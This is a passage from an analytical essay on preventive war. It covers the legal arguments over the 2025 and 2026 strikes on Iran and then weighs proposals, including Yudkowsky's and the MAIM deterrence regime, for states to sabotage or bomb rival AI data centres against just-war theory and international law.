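President Donald Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) reports that by early 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could enrich its uranium to weapons grade within days. The agencies also thought Iran had not decided to build a bomb and was at least a year from fitting one to a missile.

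American and Iranian negotiators began talks in April. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel attacked on the morning of the 13th, two days before the next round of talks. It bombed nuclear sites and missile forces and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft dropped bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and American missiles hit Isfahan. Galbraith cites an estimate of more than 1,000 dead in Iran, over 400 of them civilians. Iranian missiles had killed 24 civilians in Israel by 17 June, by Israel's count. A ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

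Israel defended its attack to the Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025* (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025). It claimed that Iran had sped up secret weapons work, called the threat "existential and imminent" and described the attack as "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting the bomb. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel, so the American case depended on Israel's.

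The phrase about a last window echoes a test that the American lawyer Michael Schmitt proposed in 2003. Under this test, a state may strike first if its enemy has irrevocably committed itself to attack, has the capability to do so, and the state will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and illegal. In *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), Schmitt applied the test to Iran and found Israel's case "colorable, but not incontestable".

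He had to loosen the conditions to reach even that verdict. Iran had no bomb, so he stretched the capability condition to include the possibility that it might soon get one. For commitment, he relied on Iranian leaders' repeated calls for Israel's destruction, arguing that those who make such threats should bear the risk of being misunderstood. He also acknowledged that the scheduled talks might mean the window was still open. With the first two conditions relaxed this far, the test depends mostly on timing, which brings it close to the now-or-never argument.

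Nicholas Tsagourias went further in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025) and judged the strikes lawful. He argues that imminence depends on context, including the scale of the possible harm, the pattern of past attacks and whether there would be a later chance to act. He also argues that a state that must absorb a nuclear strike first has no real right of self-defence. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, called the attack "almost certainly illegal", as Middle East Eye reported, because Israel was acting against a future danger and had shown no evidence of an imminent attack. Tsagourias is right that a state should not have to wait until it is hit, but Milanovic is more persuasive on the public evidence, because American intelligence did not think Iran had even decided to build a bomb.

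Iran's complaint to the UN cited the Security Council's condemnation of the Osirak raid, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). Galbraith reports that at the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American bombing.

### The war of 2026 and the claim of an existing conflict

On 28 February 2026, with more talks due the following week, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was severely disrupted.

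The Trump administration's most detailed legal defence is the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum dated 21 April. Its main claim is that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran, under way since June 2025 at the latest. It treats the June ceasefire as only a pause, since all sides kept planning for more fighting. The memorandum says the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence", and argues that a state in a continuing conflict need not show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate. A footnote also makes the now-or-never argument that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack comes before Iran has the weapon.

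Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, replied in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026). He notes that Trump had announced the "Official END" of the June war, and that the State Department had later listed it among eight wars the president had ended. His more important objection is that the memorandum confuses the law that determines when the rules for conduct in war apply with the law that determines who may resort to force. The first has a very low threshold, and capturing a single soldier can be enough to meet it. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, but few would argue that this made Russia's full-scale invasion legal.

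The memorandum also goes further than some lawyers who share its starting point. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) argues that Israel and Iran were already at war in June 2025, citing Iran's support for armed groups fighting Israel and its two missile barrages in 2024. But it also says that each major escalation must still be necessary and proportionate. Finucane notes that both barrages followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials or allies, and that the memorandum names no Iranian attack on either country between June 2025 and February 2026.

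If hostility and a broken truce were enough to justify an attack, long-standing enemies could attack each other without showing that a threat was imminent. Iran could have used the same reasoning, since Israel and the United States had bombed it in June 2025 and were planning for more strikes.

### Rubio's argument

Secretary of State Marco Rubio had offered a different defence in the first days of the war. He said the United States knew Israel was likely to attack and that Iran would "immediately come after us" in response, so American forces struck first to limit their losses. Trump contradicted him a few hours later.

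Eliav Lieblich's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (Just Security, 2026) examines the claim. One problem is that the claim depends on two predictions. If there is an 80 percent chance that Israel will attack, and an 80 percent chance that Iran will then hit American forces, the combined chance is only 64 percent. Lieblich's main objection concerns responsibility. He imagines that Isabella is about to attack Ira, who warns that he will respond by shooting a third person, Usa. If Usa has nothing to do with Isabella's plan, Usa may have some case for stopping Ira first, at least if Isabella's attack is justified. If Usa is helping Isabella, she has no such case, because she can remove the danger by withdrawing her help and urging Isabella to stop.

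The United States was in the second position, because it had planned the attack with Israel for months and was Israel's main arms supplier. Rubio's forecast was accurate, and an Iranian drone later killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. But the United States was helping to create that danger, so it could not claim that force was its last resort against it.

### Results so far

Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Other early assessments suggested that Iran could recover within months. Reuters now describes the known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, a larger physical setback than Stuxnet caused. Yet the limited attack had not removed the threat, by Washington's own account. The US Mission to the United Nations said in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026* that Iran had since "massively expanded" its missile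 production to shield its efforts to rebuild the nuclear programme.

The limited attack did not prevent the larger war, which came eight months later, and this weakens the now-or-never argument. Supporters can answer that a war with a nuclear-armed Iran would have been worse, and nobody can rule that out. But the comparison used to justify the first strike did not consider that a second might follow.

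The fighting has not ended. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June brought pauses, but in July Trump declared the latest ceasefire over (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). Another truce in August did not produce a lasting agreement. In early December talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran was claiming control of the Strait of Hormuz.

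Inspectors know less about Iran's nuclear program than they did before the bombing began. The IAEA's last estimate, for June 2025, was that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, so they cannot verify how much of the uranium survives or where it is. They also do not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant they had planned to visit on the day Israel attacked. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the agency on 19 November 2026. Any government considering another strike would have worse evidence than Israel had in 2025.

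## The case for and against attacking AI projects

No government is known to have attacked a data centre to stop an AI project. But in a little over three years, the idea has moved from one alarmed researcher's magazine essay to the policy papers of Washington think tanks. The people who discuss it disagree about who would attack whom and what the attack would prevent.

### The proposals

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, wrote in Time magazine that the most likely result of building superintelligence under current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track sales of the specialised chips. If a country outside the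 agreement built a large cluster of these chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky later explained that he wanted states to uphold a treaty with conventional force, and that he was not calling for a nuclear first strike or for violence by individuals. His essay cited no military precedent, but readers soon brought up the Osirak raid.

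Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state would begin by spying and then turn to covert sabotage, which they liken to Stuxnet. For example, hackers or blackmailed insiders could spoil a training run. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyber weapons. Bombing the data centre would be a later step, which they think is probably unnecessary. They model the regime on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return. They believe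 the great powers already live under MAIM and that governments should make it more stable.

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommends that officials rehearse, in a simulated crisis, "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. The summary cites no earlier attack as a precedent. The press made the recommendation sound stronger. Collins (2026) attributed a demand for bombing to Stokes in his headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, was more accurate, and quotes Stokes's remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes wants officials to work out which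 sites they would hit, with which weapons and at what risk of general war, including in strikes made before China has AGI. But he also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French news report. Chinese officials may not be reassured that he recommends rehearsing strikes rather than carrying them out.

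Yudkowsky wants to stop everyone, including his own country, from developing advanced AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep any one state from dominating the rest, and Stokes is concerned about China developing advanced AI first. The moral case for an attack depends a good deal on which of these aims it serves.

### How likely is an attack?

MAIM is partly a prediction. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks it into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, China will attack American AI projects and set them back by at least six months. If it does, the United States will back down because it does not want a world war. Delaney puts these probabilities at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, the second and third each assuming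 that the earlier claims hold. The chance of all three is therefore

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. On these estimates, sabotage that works technically still fails politically two times in five. They are one analyst's guesses, but for MAIM to keep the peace, the chance that the United States backs down after serious damage would have to be much higher than 60 percent.

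Burdette and Demelash, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, think war is less likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. In their framework, it depends on four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes their finding that the odds are highest if leaders believe AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state to keep its lead. Clark concludes that convincing leaders that AI is enormously powerful, as many safety advocates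 are trying to do, also gives them a reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the leader, striking a rival about to catch up, whereas under MAIM the attacker is usually the state that is behind. Another reason for doubt, given in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), is that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That could change quickly if they saw a rival going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement.

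### A rival seeking dominance

Suppose one state is close to superintelligence and another fears domination. Walzer's standard of sufficient threat covers intent, preparation and the risk of waiting. The condition about waiting is the easiest to meet, because if a small lead can become permanent, a state that waits may never get another chance to act.

Intent is much harder to show. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". That may be a good forecast, but as a justification for force it is the balance-of-power argument that Walzer rejected, since a state can fall behind without anyone meaning to injure it. Delaney notes that China would not trust a dominant United States to respect its sovereignty, given past American efforts at regime change. Vattel reasoned the same way from the record of Louis XIV. But Walzer wanted current,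 specific signs of intent. For AI, these might include leaders declaring that they will use it to overthrow a rival government, or orders to prepare a disarming attack on the rival's nuclear forces.

Active preparation is even harder to judge for AI than it was for Osirak. A model that could help plan a disarming strike can also write software and design drugs, so training it is not in itself preparation for war. Building the weapons for such a strike or breaking into a rival's nuclear command networks would count as preparation, but by then the threatened state would have a fairly ordinary case for self-defence, without any special theory about AI.

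A government that bombed a rival's AI project because the rival was ahead would therefore be waging preventive war, and on Walzer's view an unjust one. An attack to preserve a monopoly has an even weaker claim to be defence, because the target is only trying to get what the attacker already has. Covert sabotage is easier to defend morally if it kills nobody, but its legal position is unclear. The *Tallinn Manual* judged Stuxnet by the equipment it destroyed, and code that only spoils a training run might destroy none.

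### A dangerous project with no aggressor

Yudkowsky instead expects the builders of a superintelligence to lose control of it and die along with everyone else. They do not intend to injure anyone, so they do not meet Walzer's first condition, however great the danger. The other two conditions could hold, because the builders are actively making the dangerous system and, if Yudkowsky is right, it will be too late to act once they finish.

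Walzer designed his test for disputes between states, and it would be strange if a nation had to accept destruction because the people causing it were reckless rather than hostile. McMahan's theory handles this case better because it bases liability on responsibility for a threat and does not require hostile intent. In a 2005 essay on self-defence, McMahan imagined a careful driver whose car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may use force against the driver, because the driver chose to drive and knew that cars occasionally do this. Developers who keep building a system they think might be catastrophic have less excuse than the driver. The cleaners, guards and neighbours of their data centre do not share that responsibility, and only overwhelming necessity could justify killing them.

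Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is a small precedent for using force against a danger that nobody intended. The Liberian-flagged oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. When salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no government protested. The UN's International Law Commission later treated this as an example of necessity, a plea that excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. But nobody was aboard the ship, and the bombing did not hit Liberian territory. Under the Commission's rules, necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state.

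Much then depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Dipert requires near certainty, however great the harm. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain, so if he is right, his argument can pass that test. Few experts agree with him. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in January 2024, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. A risk that high would be a very good reason for regulation, inspections and hard bargaining, but it is far below Dipert's threshold for a war, which might itself go nuclear.

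The last-resort condition also applies to the attacker's own conduct. A state that bombs a reckless project abroad while running a similar one at home leaves the danger in place, and its own racing may be why the rival is hurrying. Lieblich's objection to Rubio applies here, because the state could reduce the danger by stopping its own contribution to it. Yudkowsky's ban avoids the objection by covering everyone. Diplomacy also has an advantage it lacked with Saddam Hussein, who wanted a bomb for himself. Nobody wants to lose control of a superintelligence, so builders who were persuaded that the danger is real would have their own reason to stop.

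Covert sabotage could even make things worse in this case, because tampering with a model's training may leave its builders with a system they understand less well than before.

### Would an agreed limit turn a strike into enforcement?

Walzer did not count an arms race as a threat unless one side violated a limit that both had accepted. An agreed limit on AI development would therefore matter morally. A government that promised not to train models above a certain size, and then secretly did, would give its neighbours much better evidence of danger than progress alone does. McMahan saw Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in much the same way.

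A treaty breach would not make a strike lawful. Other parties may suspend their own obligations or impose sanctions, but the UN Charter forbids them to use force. The Security Council can authorise force, but China and the United States can each veto it. A strike would resemble enforcement if governments had agreed in advance to let others destroy illegal facilities on their territory, but nuclear-armed states have shown no interest in giving such consent.

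States that never joined the treaty are a harder problem, and Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike was aimed at such a state. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a country without its consent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Attacking an outsider is therefore not "enforcement". Defenders of such an attack can reply that states have a duty not to endanger other people's lives, whether or not they sign anything. That is true, but then the danger has to justify the attack, and the treaty serves mainly as evidence of the danger. It could be quite good evidence, because if rival powers had all accepted the same burdensome limit, an outsider could less easily dismiss that limit as a pretext for holding it back.

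A limit that one state announces to the others does not have this advantage. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* suggests declaring "intervention thresholds" in advance to push other states towards cooperation. This gives those states fair warning, but a state that crosses a threshold it never agreed to has not broken an agreement.

It is uncertain whether states could agree on a limit. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Stokes sees better prospects for diplomacy since May 2026, when the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

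### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Israel could see Osirak being built and estimate when it would start up. Satellite images can also show a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing, and Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

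Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied to MAIM's critics, and Delaney draws partly on their reply for his counterarguments. He points out that ambiguity can deter. Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down. A state that begins with small acts of sabotage can also show a rival what it will not tolerate. These are reasonable explanations of how MAIM might deter, but they are less help to a government that has to decide whether its evidence is good enough to justify killing people.

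The number of targets also differs. Osirak was a single reactor, whereas AI-related targets could number in the hundreds. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit that many in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, however, notes that computing power is still very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. Both points can be true, because interrupting one training run takes much less than shutting down a country's AI industry.

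In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes are evidence that an ordinary military can damage data centres, but they have no bearing on when a state may start a war to do so. They are not a precedent for a preventive attack on an AI project, because Iran was striking back at American interests in the Gulf during a war already under way. It was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, and neither of the Gulf states it hit has nuclear weapons.

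Attacking a data centre could also harm civilians who depend on it. Osirak was not yet running when Israel destroyed it in 1981, so no one relied on it. Companies like Amazon rent out their data centres to businesses and public services, and a centre that trains advanced models may also do work that hospitals or banks need. Walzer's objection about harming people who threaten no one is stronger for data centres than it was for Osirak, even if the attack comes at night when the building is almost empty.

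The now-or-never argument also works differently for AI. Israel wanted to bomb Osirak before the reactor started up because it feared that a later strike would spread fallout. A data centre holds no comparable hazard, so bombing it is no more dangerous after training ends than before. The opportunity to strike can still disappear, because the owners can copy a finished model to other sites, and Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. Israel had an expected start-up date for Osirak, but nobody can give a date for superintelligence.

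Iraq, Syria and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China and the United States do. *Triple Risk* suggests that they might risk nuclear war anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But that crisis better supports the case for restraint, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a negotiated settlement over the airstrike on the Soviet missiles that many of his advisers first favoured. Against a nuclear power, a small attack like the one at Osirak, meant to prevent a larger war, could start one.

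A strike also might not delay the target for long. Delaney counts a delay of six months as success. The target's researchers would keep their knowledge and probably copies of their models, and they might move into hardened underground sites or spread training over many locations. Saddam responded to the Osirak strike by building a larger nuclear programme in secret. But only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a country that lost many of them might wait years for replacements, and Syria's failure to rebuild suggests that dependence on foreign suppliers can hinder recovery. Even a long delay would achieve little unless governments used it, for instance to agree on inspections or learn how to control the systems.

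### Alternatives to MAIM

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" instead. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would watch its rivals closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres and infrastructure harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and that similarly emphasises resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

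Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side total dominance. If progress is much more sudden, the fear of a decisive lead returns. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) tries to address this fear with an approach in which the United States would decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if AI made it able to, and would try to convince them of this beforehand. Delaney doubts that a promise made before a state becomes dominant can bind it afterwards. He suggests that developers might instead train their AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he expects the United States to be reluctant.

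None of these measures is sure to work, but the last-resort condition requires a state to try alternatives that have a reasonable hope of success before it attacks. A state that has not seriously tried them can hardly claim that it had to attack a rival to avoid domination.

Supporters of MAIM and its critics at RAND give opposite advice about data centres. Delaney explains that someone who wants MAIM to work should favour remote sites and imperfect cybersecurity, so that rivals can sabotage a project without killing many people or using missiles. Burdette and Demelash want dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because leaders are less tempted by an attack that will probably fail. Their advice is better if the danger is a panicked rival, but if the danger is a project that its own builders cannot control, the same defences would make it harder for anyone outside to stop it.
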